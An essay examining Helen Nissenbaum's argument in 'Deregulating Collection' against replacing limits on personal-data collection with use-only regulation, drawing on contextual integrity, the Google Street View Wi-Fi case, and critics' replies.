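# Helen Nissenbaum's "Deregulating Collection": The Case Against Regulating Only the Uses of Data

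## The proposal to regulate the use of data instead of its collection

Helen Nissenbaum is a philosopher at Cornell Tech known for contextual integrity, the theory that a flow of personal information respects privacy when it follows the legitimate norms of its social context. In *Deregulating Collection* (2017), she argues that governments should keep their limits on collecting personal data instead of regulating only how companies and agencies later use it.

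The policy Nissenbaum opposes is called use regulation. She finds behind it a belief she calls "big data exceptionalism", which holds that the projected benefits of data science are incompatible with limiting collection to protect privacy. Someone might favor use regulation without holding this belief, just because nobody reads consent forms. But the main texts in favor of use regulation argue both from unread consent forms and from big data exceptionalism, and the latter gives them much of their urgency.

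### Fair information principles and consent

Modern data protection law developed from five principles proposed in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a 1973 report by an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. The principles cover computerized records about people. No system of such records may exist in secret. People must be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organization uses it, to correct it, and to prevent information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent. Organizations that keep the records must make sure the data are reliable and guard against misuse.

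None of the five limits what an organization may collect. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, introduced an explicit limit in the guidelines it adopted on 23 September 1980. Under these guidelines, "there should be limits to the collection of personal data," and collectors should use lawful and fair means. Two further principles, which the OECD (2013) revision retains, concern use. A collector must specify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and later uses must be compatible with those purposes unless the person consents or the law authorizes otherwise.

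The older model already regulated use by tying the permitted uses of data to a purpose that the collector declared at the start. The newer proposal would loosen both this requirement and the cap on collection.

American privacy practice came to rely mainly on notice and consent, under which collection is considered acceptable once people have heard about it and agreed, usually by clicking a button under a privacy policy. Susan Landau recalls in *Control use of data to protect privacy* that in 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission called notice the fundamental principle and ranked choice, or consent, second. She argues that these principles made sense as long as people could notice data being collected and react to it.

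### The case for use regulation

Craig Mundie, then senior advisor to the chief executive of Microsoft, argued for regulating the use of data instead of its collection in "Privacy Pragmatism", an essay for a general audience in *Foreign Affairs* in the spring of 2014. Within weeks, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists and engineers from outside government, took up the proposal in *Big Data and Privacy* (2014). The report calls Mundie's essay "cogent", and its working group included both Mundie and Eric Schmidt, the executive chairman of Google. A companion policy report, the Executive Office of the President's *Big Data* (2014), came out of a review led by the presidential counselor John Podesta. Landau, a researcher at Worcester Polytechnic Institute with no corporate post like Mundie's or Schmidt's, reached a similar conclusion in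 *Science* in January 2015.

Their argument rests on four premises, which need separating because a reader can accept some and reject others.

**Consent no longer works.** PCAST wrote that users read and understand privacy notices before clicking only in "some fantasy world". The council called this a kind of market failure, in which the provider drafts complex terms with plenty of legal help and the user gives them a few seconds because the transaction can't go ahead otherwise. Mundie gave the example of a 5,700-word license agreement that let the software maker use the customer's computer to generate Bitcoin, in language so vague that even a careful reader might have missed it. Landau cites a 2008 estimate that an average reader would need 244 hours to read the privacy policies of every website she visited in a year.

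Reading privacy notices wouldn't be enough anyway, because one person's consent can expose another. The retailer Target, for example, used other customers' buying patterns to infer a teenager's pregnancy from her vitamin purchases. Landau quotes an article by Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum for this point, so Nissenbaum agrees with Landau here. In an earlier article, Nissenbaum had already argued that notice and consent is fundamentally flawed because it assumes that people can grasp all the relevant facts when they agree. Her remedy was a set of substantive norms for each context, including norms on what websites may collect.

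PCAST concluded that limits on collecting and retaining data would become unenforceable except through "severe and economically damaging measures", and it advised policymakers to assume that data, once created, are permanent. The White House report called limiting collection "challenging, if not impossible". PCAST distinguishes data "born digital", such as an email or a click, from data "born analog", which arise when a camera, microphone or other sensor picks up something in the physical world. A sensor almost always records more than its immediate task requires, because extra signal helps to overcome noise and because it is cheaper to put a standard phone camera into a home alarm than to design a special one. What the recording reveals may become apparent only after someone combines it with another data set or invents a new algorithm. A regulator who wanted to stop the collection of sensitive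 data would therefore often be unable to tell which data were sensitive.

The premise is stronger for sensors than for software. PCAST says that when a program is designed to gather information unrelated to its stated purpose, the over-collection can in principle be recognized at the time. It also leaves a little room for collection rules in explicitly private settings such as health measurement, if meaningful consent becomes possible there.

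Mundie argues that the value of data appears only after collection. His best example is a 2011 study at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente. By his account, researchers searched the medical records of 3.2 million people and found that children whose mothers took antidepressants during pregnancy had twice the risk of an autism spectrum disorder. Nobody had gathered the records to answer that question, and Mundie doubts that a smaller study of volunteers would have found the link. He infers that governments should not prevent the collection and long retention of data that might have some undiscovered use. But Kaiser held those records because it had treated the patients. The example supports keeping data and reusing them for research, but it is much weaker support for letting a company with no such relationship gather them.

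Landau adds a case from national security. She served on a National Academies committee that looked for software alternatives to the National Security Agency's bulk collection of telephone records. The committee found none that would yield the same information, because a new suspect's past calls are available only if an agency was already collecting everybody's. It took no position on whether the program should continue, but said that, given bulk collection, controlling use was the only way to protect privacy.

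PCAST's first recommendation is that policymakers should pay more attention to the "actual uses" of big data and less to how organizations collect and analyze it. It defines actual uses as "specific events where something happens" that can harm a person or group or have other bad consequences for them. In such an event, a program typically acts on raw data or on the results of analysis. On this view, harm arises only at use, because stored data do nothing by themselves and neither does a program without data. Mundie argues more bluntly that data cannot be misused unless they are used.

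If that definition counts any event that can cause harm as a "use," then it is trivially true that harm arises only at use, and the open question is whether collecting or holding data can ever be such an event. PCAST assumes that they can't. In a footnote, it makes one exception for child pornography, which society finds so repugnant that the law punishes mere possession.

Three of the four premises, that consent forms are useless, that sensors are everywhere and that data can have unforeseen benefits, suggest that limits on collection are weak or block too many benefits. Only the claim about harm implies that people lose nothing of value when the limits are removed. A reader who doubts that claim can still think the limits' drawbacks justify removing them, but has to weigh those drawbacks against what people would lose.

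### What would replace the limits

The advocates still wanted to protect data after collection. Mundie wanted every piece of personal data to carry a "wrapper" of metadata, a machine-readable label containing the rules for its use. Programs would need permission to open the wrapper. He modeled this on the digital rights management that stops people from copying films. Regulators would audit the programs, and courts would treat violations as serious crimes, because a company might write off even a large fine as a cost of doing business. His scheme also required verified identities for people, programs, computers and the roles in which people use them. Such a system would be burdensome and would have privacy problems of its own.

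PCAST preferred to have intermediaries make privacy choices for consumers. A consumer would adopt a ready-made privacy profile from an organization such as the American Civil Liberties Union or Consumer Reports, the organization would vet apps against it, and companies would have to conform to it. Landau described "accountable http", a protocol from researchers at MIT that logs each access to restricted data so that an auditor can later check for violations. The logs don't prevent violations, and as of 2015 the system had been tried only on a small scale.

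### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

Advocates could cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which predates the fair information principles, as evidence that rules on use can be effective. The Act governs the agencies that compile reports on people's finances for lenders, employers, insurers and landlords. According to Landau, it strictly limits access to a person's credit information, essentially to decisions about credit and employment and to court orders, but does not control collection. The White House report adds that agencies must keep the data accurate and complete, that people may see and correct their files, and that a person who is refused credit because of a report must receive notice.

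The Act is a good counterexample to the idea that use regulation means lax regulation, but it also shows that a rule listing forbidden uses doesn't protect people from the uses it leaves out. The White House report describes a market in unregulated consumer scores built for advertisers. These scores can influence access to housing or judgments about job security, but the Act doesn't cover them. Landau finds a similar gap in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008. A woman who learns from a test that she carries a mutation with a high risk of breast cancer is protected when she applies for health insurance or a job, but not when she applies for life, disability or long-term care insurance.

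It also matters who decides which uses are allowed. The technology publisher O'Reilly's article *In the age of connected devices, will our privacy regulations be good enough?* classes both statutes as "command and control" regulation, in which the government decides. It says more recent discussions tend to let industry determine which uses are acceptable and what counts as harm. PCAST called for laws with civil or criminal penalties but considered it outside its charge to choose which harms should be regulated. The credit statute therefore shows that strict use rules are possible, but not that the 2014 proposals would have produced them.

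### Adding use rules and removing collection limits

Nissenbaum opposes replacing limits on data collection with rules on data use. Her thesis is compatible with passing more statutes like the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as long as the limits on collection stay in place. Texts of the period differ in how far they favor replacing those limits.

Some people wanted privacy protections to deal exclusively with controversial uses, according to *Why Collection Matters* (Brookman 2013), which opposes that view. PCAST's detailed recommendations go further than its "more" and "less" suggest. The council judged rules on collection, storage and retention unlikely to be effective, and said the same of "a priori limitations on applications", which seems to include the old duty to name a purpose in advance. It also reinterpreted the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a set of principles that the Obama administration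 had issued in 2012. One of these was a right to "Focused Collection", meaning reasonable limits on what companies gather and keep. PCAST removed most of this right's content by writing that it "should be about use rather than collection".

The companion White House report is milder, and finds notice and consent adequate for most of consumers' ordinary, direct dealings with companies. It says that attention to responsible use "does not mean ignoring the context of collection", and asks whether there is information that nobody should be allowed to collect or use under any circumstances. It recommends studying the matter. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *President's Counselor Makes Recommendations on Privacy and Other Values* (2014), a law firm's summary, the open question was whether a responsible-use framework should supplement notice and consent or replace it. Landau, too, would keep notice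 for transparency and consent for certain kinds of data.

Critics at the time had no doubt that supporters of the proposal wanted to remove limits on data collection. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) titled his piece *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*.

### Publication history

Nissenbaum presented the paper at the University of Pennsylvania on 18 February 2016, with Chloé Bakalar of Princeton as discussant. The announcement, University of Pennsylvania's *Must Privacy Give Way to Use Regulation?* (2016), already contains the complaint that the case for use regulation "plays suspiciously well" with the information industry's business model. She lectured on the subject at Brown University in March, and Schneier (2016) reported that lecture to a wide readership in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use*. He applied the term "big data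 exceptionalism" to the policy of regulating only use, whereas Nissenbaum applies it in her abstract to the supposed conflict between big data and limits on collection.

The 42-page manuscript is dated 1 May 2017. It appeared on SSRN, an online repository for working papers, on 28 December 2017, with "Deregulating Collection" added to the start of its title. In 2019, the University of Pennsylvania Press published the argument as chapter 10 of Delli Carpini's collection *Digital Media and Democratic Futures*, under the title of the Penn talk, which did not include those words.

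## Why contextual integrity puts conditions on collection

Advocates of use regulation assume that people lose nothing when a company merely gathers data about them. Contextual integrity implies that they can lose privacy at that moment, because under the theory, privacy depends on how information passes between parties, regardless of what the recipient does with it later. Nissenbaum developed the theory in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010) and restated it as four theses in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), which also draws on her 2017 paper.

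### The four theses

The first thesis is that privacy is the appropriate flow of personal information. Nissenbaum uses "flow" as a neutral word for any passage of information from one party to another, because words like "share" and "collect" carry assumptions. A competing view is that privacy means secrecy, which implies that people must give up some privacy whenever security, convenience or medicine requires information about them. On Nissenbaum's definition, a tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, because landlords normally receive that information. Big data exceptionalism looks more plausible to someone who thinks of privacy as secrecy, since nobody can analyze data that people keep secret.

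According to the second thesis, a flow is appropriate when it conforms to the informational norms of its social context. Contexts are domains of social life, such as healthcare, education or friendship, each with its own roles, activities and purposes. Their norms, which notice and consent lacks, may be laws or customs. For example, coworkers don't ask about each other's salaries, but the tax authorities demand to know them.

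The third thesis is that a complete norm has five parameters. In *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015), Nissenbaum gives the example of a mortgage applicant who signs a waiver so that the bank can get her credit report from the credit bureau Equifax. The applicant is the subject of the information, Equifax is the sender, the bank is the recipient, and the type of information is whatever a credit report contains. The fifth parameter, the transmission principle, is the condition under which the information may pass, in this case the signed waiver. Consent is a familiar transmission principle, but others include confidentiality, legal compulsion, purchase and a judge's warrant.

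Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin ran two large surveys to test whether people think in these terms. Respondents judged short scenarios, and Nissenbaum reports that they were sensitive to all five parameters and that people could interpret the same scenario differently if it left some parameters out. The surveys support the theory as a description of what people expect, but they don't show that those expectations deserve protection.

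The fourth thesis addresses that gap. A flow that breaches an established norm is suspect, but it may still be better than the norm. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favor of the norm because it probably reflects a compromise society has already reached among competing interests. She admits that critics may find this naive, since practices also become established because they suit the powerful.

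The evaluation that follows has three layers. The first considers who gains and who loses, in money, risk and power. The second considers ethical and political values such as fairness, free speech and autonomy. The third, which is distinctive to the theory, considers the purposes of the context. In healthcare, for example, patients who fear that their medical records will reach employers may lie to their doctors or avoid them, and other people's health may suffer too. The purposes of healthcare can also override a patient's wishes, as when public health officials need records to contain an infection. Those purposes might well also count in favor of research like the Kaiser Permanente study that Mundie cited.

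### Collection as a flow

A norm's five parameters specify who may receive what kind of information, about whom, from whom and on what condition. None of them refers to use, so a flow to the wrong recipient breaches the norm as soon as the information arrives. Collection is a flow of information to the collector, so it can violate privacy even if the collector never looks at what was collected.

Nissenbaum illustrates this with a shopping cart. People used to argue that if fellow shoppers can see what is in your cart, you have no privacy claim against a data broker who compiles the same facts. She replies that ten different people seeing your cart on ten occasions differs from one party recording and storing its contents. The recipient is different, and the broker gets a purchase history that none of the ten shoppers has, which is arguably also a different type of information. A video camera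 in a public place also changes the transmission principle, because people on a street can normally see who is looking at them but can't see who is watching through the camera.

Contextual integrity allows any collection that satisfies the norms of its context, or that does better than those norms on the three-layer evaluation, even if the collector could have gathered less. Nissenbaum denies that an eavesdropper always violates the privacy of the people talking, and she rejects definitions that equate privacy with data minimization, the principle that organizations may gather only the data they need for a stated purpose. In her 2015 article, she argued that this principle means little if the collector can choose the purpose, because a company that declares a broad enough purpose can justify gathering almost anything.

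### Google's Street View cars

Between 2007 and 2010, the cars that photographed streets for Google's maps also carried antennas that recorded Wi-Fi signals from nearby homes and businesses. The federal appeals judge Jay Bybee (2013) wrote in *Joffe v. Google* that the equipment recorded each network's name, router number and signal strength, which help phones work out where they are. From unencrypted networks, it also took "payload data", the content people were sending or receiving as the car drove by, such as emails, passwords and documents. In total, the cars gathered about 600 gigabytes of data in more than 30 countries.

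In *WiFi data collection* (2010), Google apologized and said it had recorded payload data by mistake. It said that experimental code from 2006 had ended up in the cars' software, that the project's leaders had not wanted the data, and that no Google product had used it. It added that it would typically have only fragments, since the equipment changed channels about five times a second. But according to Webtorials (2012), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) investigation found that the engineer who wrote the code thought payload data might be useful for other Google services. Investigators who analyzed more than 200 gigabytes also concluded that some of the data accurately showed the communications of people who were often identifiable.

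In her 2016 lecture at Brown, Nissenbaum said that Google's recording is not an issue for someone who believes in big data exceptionalism, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *NYU professor questions big data collection*. The newspaper doesn't report whether she analyzed the case by the theory's parameters, but the theory is easy to apply to an email that a resident sends over her home Wi-Fi.

| Parameter | The flow she expects | The flow to the car |
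|---|---|---|
| Subject | The resident and anyone she mentions | The same people |
| Sender | The resident | The resident, without knowing it |
| Recipient | Her correspondent, through an internet provider | Google |
| Information type | A personal email | All or part of the same email |
| Transmission principle | She chooses to send it, in confidence | Google intercepts it without telling her |

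The recipient and the transmission principle have both changed, so the recording breaches the norms of private correspondence. Google argued in court that data on an unencrypted network are "readily accessible to the general public". Nissenbaum's answer to the similar argument about the shopping cart applies here too. A passerby's ability to pick up the signal doesn't make it appropriate for a company to record signals from street after street.

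The evaluation also goes against Google. Residents ran the risk that someone would see their passwords and messages, while Google says it got nothing from the data. Its location service didn't need this content either. Webtorials reports that Google disabled the capture of it in May 2010 so it could resume collecting location data. The collection was also unfair to residents, who bore the risk but had no say and received no benefit.

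The purposes of the context are harder to state, because a home network carries family conversations, bank transactions, medical searches and much else. Nissenbaum's 2015 discussion of telephone companies suggests an approach. US law lets phone companies intercept calls only for limited reasons, such as checking service quality or protecting their property. She argues that laxer rules could discourage intimate or political conversation, and so harm the relationships and politics that depend on it. Permission to record home Wi-Fi could have the same effect.

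A law that permitted recording like Google's would be public, and people would adjust to it. This answers a possible objection from defenders of use regulation, that the recording discouraged nobody while it was secret. The objection also does not account for the power Google gained over residents by holding their messages, which is central to Nissenbaum's separate argument about domination.

Under a use-only rule, Google could have kept the 600 gigabytes of data, because by its own account it had done nothing with the data that PCAST would count as a use. The rule would forbid Google from logging in with the passwords, but would give it no reason to delete them or to stop the cars from collecting more.

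This is an easy case for collection limits, however. The software in the cars gathered information unrelated to its purpose, and even PCAST thought regulators could in principle recognize such collection. American law also had a collection rule that arguably applied, the Wiretap Act, which makes people liable for intentionally intercepting electronic communications even if they never use them. Bybee and his colleagues rejected Google's claim to an exemption and let the lawsuit proceed. EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, notes that the court later narrowed its ruling to the holding that Wi-Fi data are not a "radio communication" under the Act. The FCC had been more lenient. JD Supra reports that it wrote that the collection was not necessarily unlawful just because Google admitted it should not have happened.

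### Footprints and data primitives

People have norms about emails and diagnoses because they understand what these are, but a sensor records something more basic. Nissenbaum explains the difference with an example from page 9 of the 2017 paper, repeated in the 2019 article, in which the same mark takes on more meaning as it is interpreted. Someone walking on a beach sees an impression in the damp sand. Up close, they see that it is a footprint, probably a man's, with a long middle toe. A skilled tracker might see that the man was running or had a limp, or even recognize the size 10 print of an escaped prisoner.

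Nissenbaum calls the digital equivalents of the bare impression "data primitives", such as the electrical pulse from a mouse click, a reading from a motion detector or a pair of GPS coordinates. A pulse may turn out to be an order for shoes or a search for syphilis on a medical website, but people have no norms about pulses. A manufacturer of smart lighting and heating systems told her that privacy could not be designed into its products because they used only data from temperature, light and motion sensors. But those readings can reveal where people are in a building and how many are in a room.

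This is a serious difficulty for collection limits. If recording a pulse breaches no norm until someone interprets it, an advocate of use regulation can say that under Nissenbaum's theory the violation occurs at the stage of use. She points out that rival theories have the same problem, since anyone who wants to protect particular data has to explain why they matter, and so has to say what they mean. This defends her theory well against its rivals, but it doesn't support collection limits over use regulation, which can apply once someone has interpreted the data.

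Her better argument is that collectors often know in advance what the data will mean, since companies that look for valuable information in raw signals have a good idea of what they will find. Location data is an example. Few people have opinions about coordinates, but people do have opinions about who should know that they are in a hospital. They also accept a map app obtaining their location but object when a flashlight app does. If a company gathers coordinates to learn which places people visit, the norms about those places are a reason to restrict the gathering.

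The argument fails when nobody can foresee what a signal will reveal, the situation PCAST stressed. Nissenbaum thinks waiting for clear breaches is untenable, and recalls that the United States took decades to restrict the flow of Social Security numbers after people had warned of the danger. But she also writes that she has no clear set of recommendations. No existing norm forbids recording sensor data of unknown significance, so a limit on collecting it would have to be justified by caution about future harm or by the collector's power.

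### Use as a sixth parameter

Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalizing the theory, has urged her to add use to the five parameters. He notes that American law often refers to use, including in the privacy rules for health and financial information. In 2019, Nissenbaum wrote that she was "increasingly persuaded" because of corporate takeovers. The law may restrict or prohibit the transfer of data from one company to another, but the second company can get the data anyway by buying the first. A condition on use could still bind the new owner.

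Nissenbaum doesn't reject use rules, and she concedes that conditions on flow can miss some abuses. But adding use as a sixth parameter would not turn her theory into a case for regulating only use. A flow has to satisfy every parameter of a norm, so another parameter makes the norm stricter. A company that planned a harmless use of the data would still breach the norm if it was the wrong recipient.

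### Norms that drift

Some critics doubt that contextual integrity can protect privacy at all. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), the law professor Mihailis Diamantis predicts that if courts adopted it as a legal standard, it would favor data-hungry companies over individuals, even if judges were neutral. He grants that it gives sensible answers in current cases, for instance that Street View should not show people's faces, but he worries about what skilled lawyers would do with it over many years.

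Part of the trouble is that the theory is vague. It asks judges to consider freedom, efficiency, security, democracy and other values without ranking them. People can also dispute which context applies. Nissenbaum has compared searching on Google to doing research in a public library, where a patron's reading history is confidential. Google could answer that its users are consumers, or products that it offers to advertisers. It could also accept the comparison and point out that Diamantis had to show his driver's license to get his son a library card, so perhaps Google may demand identification before a search.

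His argument about gradual change is more damaging to collection limits, because it turns the theory's presumption in favor of established norms against those limits. If a company expands its collection in small enough steps, no step departs noticeably from what people expect, and the theory then treats the result as the new norm. Judges' mistakes won't cancel out, because a company that wrongly loses a case can alter its practice slightly and try again. When a company wrongly wins, individuals can't easily reopen the question, and people get used to the practice in the meantime. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, describe how repeated exposure to cameras and sensors on doorbells, glasses and watches leads to resignation, which then affects what citizens and lawmakers consider reasonable. Nissenbaum herself said in 2010, in a remark Diamantis quotes, that the theory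 "appears to provide no buffer" against such shifts.

Her later work partly answers this objection. In 2015, Nissenbaum argued that neither a company's business model nor its technology can define a context. Otherwise Mark Zuckerberg would have been right by definition when he said that Facebook had changed privacy norms by changing how information flowed. This argument also rules out describing Google's users as products. In 2019, she added that an evaluator can assess a practice by interests, values and purposes without first finding an older norm to compare it with. A judge could therefore reject a practice that has become normal, and Diamantis goes too far when he writes that the theory offers no recourse. But her answer relies more heavily on the values that he finds vague.

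It is more promising for legislators to apply the theory than for judges to do so. Nissenbaum described her 2015 article as an attempt to give a rationale for policy more than a set of explicit rules. Legislators could use the theory to decide which flows to forbid and then write a fixed prohibition, like the one in the Wiretap Act. The judges in the Street View case had to decide what "radio communication" means, but they didn't have to weigh efficiency against democracy or ask whether residents had grown used to passing cars. Diamantis similarly proposes banning certain practices, such as facial recognition in public spaces, however accustomed to them people become, though he wonders whether a theory with such bans would still be contextual integrity. He also considers legislators easier for industry to capture than judges, so fixed rules would not remove the danger.

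Diamantis fears that companies will expand data collection little by little until nobody objects. His objection gives little support to use regulation, which would permit the whole expansion at once, and he does not argue for it.

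## Nissenbaum's arguments against use-only regulation, and the replies

Contextual integrity explains how collecting data can wrong people, but it doesn't show that a government could stop the collection or that stopping it would do more good than harm. Advocates of use-only regulation say that limits on collection can't work and would deprive the public of too much. Nissenbaum disputes both claims and questions whose interests use-only regulation serves. She also argues that collectors gain power over people merely by holding their data.

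### Whether governments can limit collection

In her 2016 lecture at Brown, Nissenbaum called the belief that nobody can stop data collection "big data supremacy," according to The Brown Daily Herald. People who hold this belief conclude that governments can regulate only use. She answered that "difficult does not mean impossible." Ending the narcotics trade or financial fraud is difficult too, but governments keep trying.

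Her answer works against anyone who argues that a law should be repealed because it is imperfectly enforced. It works less well against PCAST, which said that limits on collection could not be enforced without economically damaging measures. Narcotics is an awkward example to use in reply, because critics of drug prohibition often cite the cost of enforcement as a reason to legalize drugs. Fraud is a better example, since laws against it are worth having even though many fraudsters escape. But much data collection has legitimate value and fraud has none, so a limit on collection can do harm even when everybody obeys it.

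Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, provides some evidence of the burdens of regulation. The law professor Jane Bambauer (2024), in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law*, cites studies which found that investment in new technology companies faltered after the GDPR, and that shoppers needed 21 percent more search terms and visited 16 percent more websites before buying something online. These burdens matter, but they are far from making the law unworkable. They also can't be attributed to limits on collection alone, because the GDPR restricts use as well. Bambauer attributes much of the burden to the law's reliance on consent, which Nissenbaum also considers a poor safeguard.

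Use rules must be feasible too. Landau, who favors them, calls direct control of use "easier said than done." Nissenbaum told an audience at Brown that even the European Union, which badly wanted to restrain Facebook and Google, seemed to have had little effect. The Brown Daily Herald reports this as a point about the use of data. The EU's experience makes her own hopes for regulation look optimistic, but it counts at least as much against relying on use rules alone. Collection is sometimes easier to police than use. An outside researcher can often check what a phone app transmits, while the company's later use of the data happens on its own computers.

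Companies also helped make collection hard to limit. One of Schneier's readers quotes an essay by the law professor Chris Hoofnagle, which Schneier recommended. In the quoted passage, Hoofnagle says that the companies that now call privacy notices unreadable wrote those notices, and that technologists built systems that made privacy impossible before they proposed a "pragmatic" alternative. If so, limiting collection is hard partly because of design decisions that a law could change.

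The philosopher Firmin DeBrabander makes a more recent version of the infeasibility argument, reluctantly concluding that resistance is futile. By Khawaja's (2024) summary, he argues that companies already have our data and the means to get the rest, that individual countermeasures fail, and that government moves too slowly. But existing files contain nothing about where people will go next year or about children not yet born. And a government too slow to regulate collection would probably be too slow to regulate use as well.

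### Whose interests the proposal serves

Nissenbaum's complaint that use regulation suits the information industry contains two arguments. One is about the motives of the proposal's supporters. Companies that profit from collecting data have an obvious reason to say that nobody can limit it, so their claims need checking. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute the proposal, because a policy can benefit Microsoft and still be right. Nissenbaum herself seems to give the point limited weight. In her abstract, she mentions it first and then introduces the flaws in the reasoning with "more importantly."

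Nissenbaum's other argument is about what the companies will do with the data. In an excerpt that the University of Pennsylvania published with its announcement of her 2016 talk, she observes that a few private, global companies hold a vast portion of the data available for analysis. People deal directly with some, such as Apple and Facebook, while others, such as insurers and credit card companies, build up large stores of data in the background. She questions the "faith" that these collectors are close enough to the public to pursue knowledge that serves individuals or the common good. It is fair to ask whether these companies have any reason to deliver the benefits to society that advocates of use regulation promise.

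In her lecture she illustrated this with emojis: a smile where a company's interests matched the public's, a neutral face where consumers got no benefit, and a frown where the use of data went against the public interest.

A defender of the companies can reply that they don't need public spirit to serve people well, because they often profit by giving people what they want. Bambauer argues that big data benefits consumers mainly by making it cheaper and easier to match buyers well to sellers, borrowers to loans and so on, which is also what companies want. In reply to the point about dominant companies, she argues that consent rules favor giants like Google and Amazon, which are best placed to obtain and manage millions of consents. One of the GDPR studies she cites found that large retailers gained relative to small ones.

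This is a good reason to doubt that strict privacy law always hurts incumbents. It applies less to the kind of limit Nissenbaum prefers, a substantive rule that bars some parties from gathering certain information at all, because such a rule gives no advantage to a company with a large compliance department. The rule might still protect incumbents if they keep the data they gathered before it took effect and newcomers can't catch up.

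### How much the public would gain

Big data exceptionalism also rests on the assumption that the public would lose a great deal if governments limited collection. In the version of her abstract for a 2018 lecture at Columbia, Nissenbaum calls the claims about what is at stake for the public "exaggerated" and says that big data exceptionalism "offers no guarantee" of the benefits of data science. Permission to collect data doesn't oblige anyone to do anything useful with them. A company that records people's sleep through their watches may use the data only to sell more mattresses and never to study insomnia.

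Bambauer accepts that the benefits of collecting personal data aren't guaranteed. Once a company has the data, she writes, it may use them to match applicants to loans or to compile "sucker lists" of people who are easy to defraud. But no policy guarantees its benefits, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that the benefits are small.

She gives two examples of large ones. A study of mortgages in the San Francisco Bay Area found that applicants in counties where privacy was the default paid higher interest rates and defaulted more often than those in counties where data sharing was the default. Banks in the privacy-default counties knew less about each applicant, so they matched people to loans less well. In South Korea, the public health authority published the time-stamped movements of people who had tested positive for COVID, so that others could work out whether they had been exposed.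 By one estimate, this prevented 200,000 cases and 7,700 deaths over the next four months.

Neither example requires unlimited collection. A lender's access to an applicant's financial history is a familiar flow with a clear purpose, and Nissenbaum allows public health needs to override patients' wishes. But the examples show that a badly drawn limit could do serious harm, which may be hard to notice because nobody knows which infections a different rule would have prevented. Ben Shahar similarly argues in *At What Cost?* that privacy rules restrict uses of data with "enormous social value" and that researchers rarely study what is lost as a result. If he is right about the lack of research, it's too early to be confident that the benefits are enormous, or that Nissenbaum is right to call them exaggerated.

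Nissenbaum also blames "misconceptions and ambiguities of key terms." Her abstract doesn't list the terms, but "use" is probably one of them. Hoofnagle observes, in a passage of his essay quoted by Schneier's readers, that PCAST's framework doesn't count analyzing data as using them. Under that framework, a retailer that worked out from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant, and then did nothing, would not have used her data.

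"Collection" has a similar problem, since the retailer has learned a new fact about her without gathering anything new. When someone at Brown asked Nissenbaum what counts as big data, she laughed and said her head was "breaking thinking about when data comes into existence," The Brown Daily Herald reports. Both sides need to settle when that happens, because if inference is neither collection nor use, a law could limit both without limiting inference.

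### Domination

In her most ambitious argument, Nissenbaum denies that stored data are harmless until someone uses them. She draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit's republican conception of liberty. On this view, people are unfree if somebody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person never does, whereas on a more familiar view they are free as long as nobody interferes with them. The traditional example of unfreedom without interference is a slave with a kind master. Nobody stops the slave from doing as he likes, but he depends on the master's continued goodwill and will probably take care not to lose it.

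Nissenbaum applies this to data. "Simply having the data gives actors the power," she said at Brown, even if they don't exercise it. Someone who knows about a person's debts, illnesses or affairs could expose her, refuse her a job or pressure her into an agreement. So a company or government that holds such information about millions of people can choose to interfere with any of them. Schneier found this argument very strong and concluded that the collector's power over us is itself a harm. If so, PCAST was wrong to think that harm arises only when someone acts on the data.

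Schneier summarizes domination as the extent to which one person can interfere in another's affairs. Nissenbaum put it more narrowly at Brown, saying that freedom requires that others not have the power to act toward us "in an arbitrary way." The word "arbitrary" matters because republicans accept that a free society has police, who can lock up almost anyone, as long as the law controls what the police do.

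A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that this gives defenders of use regulation a reply. If domination means the mere ability to interfere, every government dominates its citizens. But if it means legal authority to interfere arbitrarily, a government "can prevent domination by regulating use and not collection." For example, a company that may use medical data only for treatment, and faces prosecution for any other use, no longer has legal authority to interfere with people arbitrarily.

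Nissenbaum can't dismiss this reply, because her own theory, contextual integrity, relies on something like it. Under that theory, patients can appropriately give their diagnoses to doctors, although doctors could do a lot of damage with what they know. Patients are safe largely because doctors have a duty of confidentiality and can lose their licenses. Those rules govern what doctors do after they receive the information. If such rules can make a doctor's knowledge acceptable, rules on use could in principle do the same for a data broker's.

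Whether they would do so in practice depends partly on detection. A patient has some chance of finding out that her doctor talked, but someone turned down for an apartment may never learn that a purchased profile was the reason. Enforcement is also uncertain. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had long maintained that a company acts unfairly or deceptively if it applies material changes in its privacy policy to data it already has, but Brookman and G. S. Hans noted in 2013 that courts had rarely tested this theory.

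The strongest answer to the commenter is that the rules can change after the data have been collected. If a legislature repeals a limit on use, companies can immediately exploit everything they gathered while it was in force, whereas if it repeals a limit on collection, they have no records from the years when the limit applied. Schneier guesses that companies fight collection limits harder than use limits because they expect to loosen the use rules gradually once they have the data. He offers no evidence for this, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because a person is less secure when their safety depends on a future legislature keeping a rule than when no file on them exists.

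The law professor William Simon doubts slippery-slope arguments against surveillance, such as the claim that officials will use permission for legitimate surveillance as an excuse for more. He says one can make such arguments against virtually any kind of law enforcement. The domination argument is different because it doesn't predict that anyone will abuse the data. But the argument that the rules might be repealed does depend on what might happen later, so Simon's objection limits it. The legal limits on almost any power might one day fail, so that possibility alone can't settle whether to grant the power. The decision also depends on how likely the rules are to last and how much damage the data could do if they didn't.

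Some people make the weaker objection that companies have only the power that users give them in exchange for free services. But Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, observes that people are increasingly unable to opt out of dealing with technology firms. Data brokers also collect information about people who have never heard of them.

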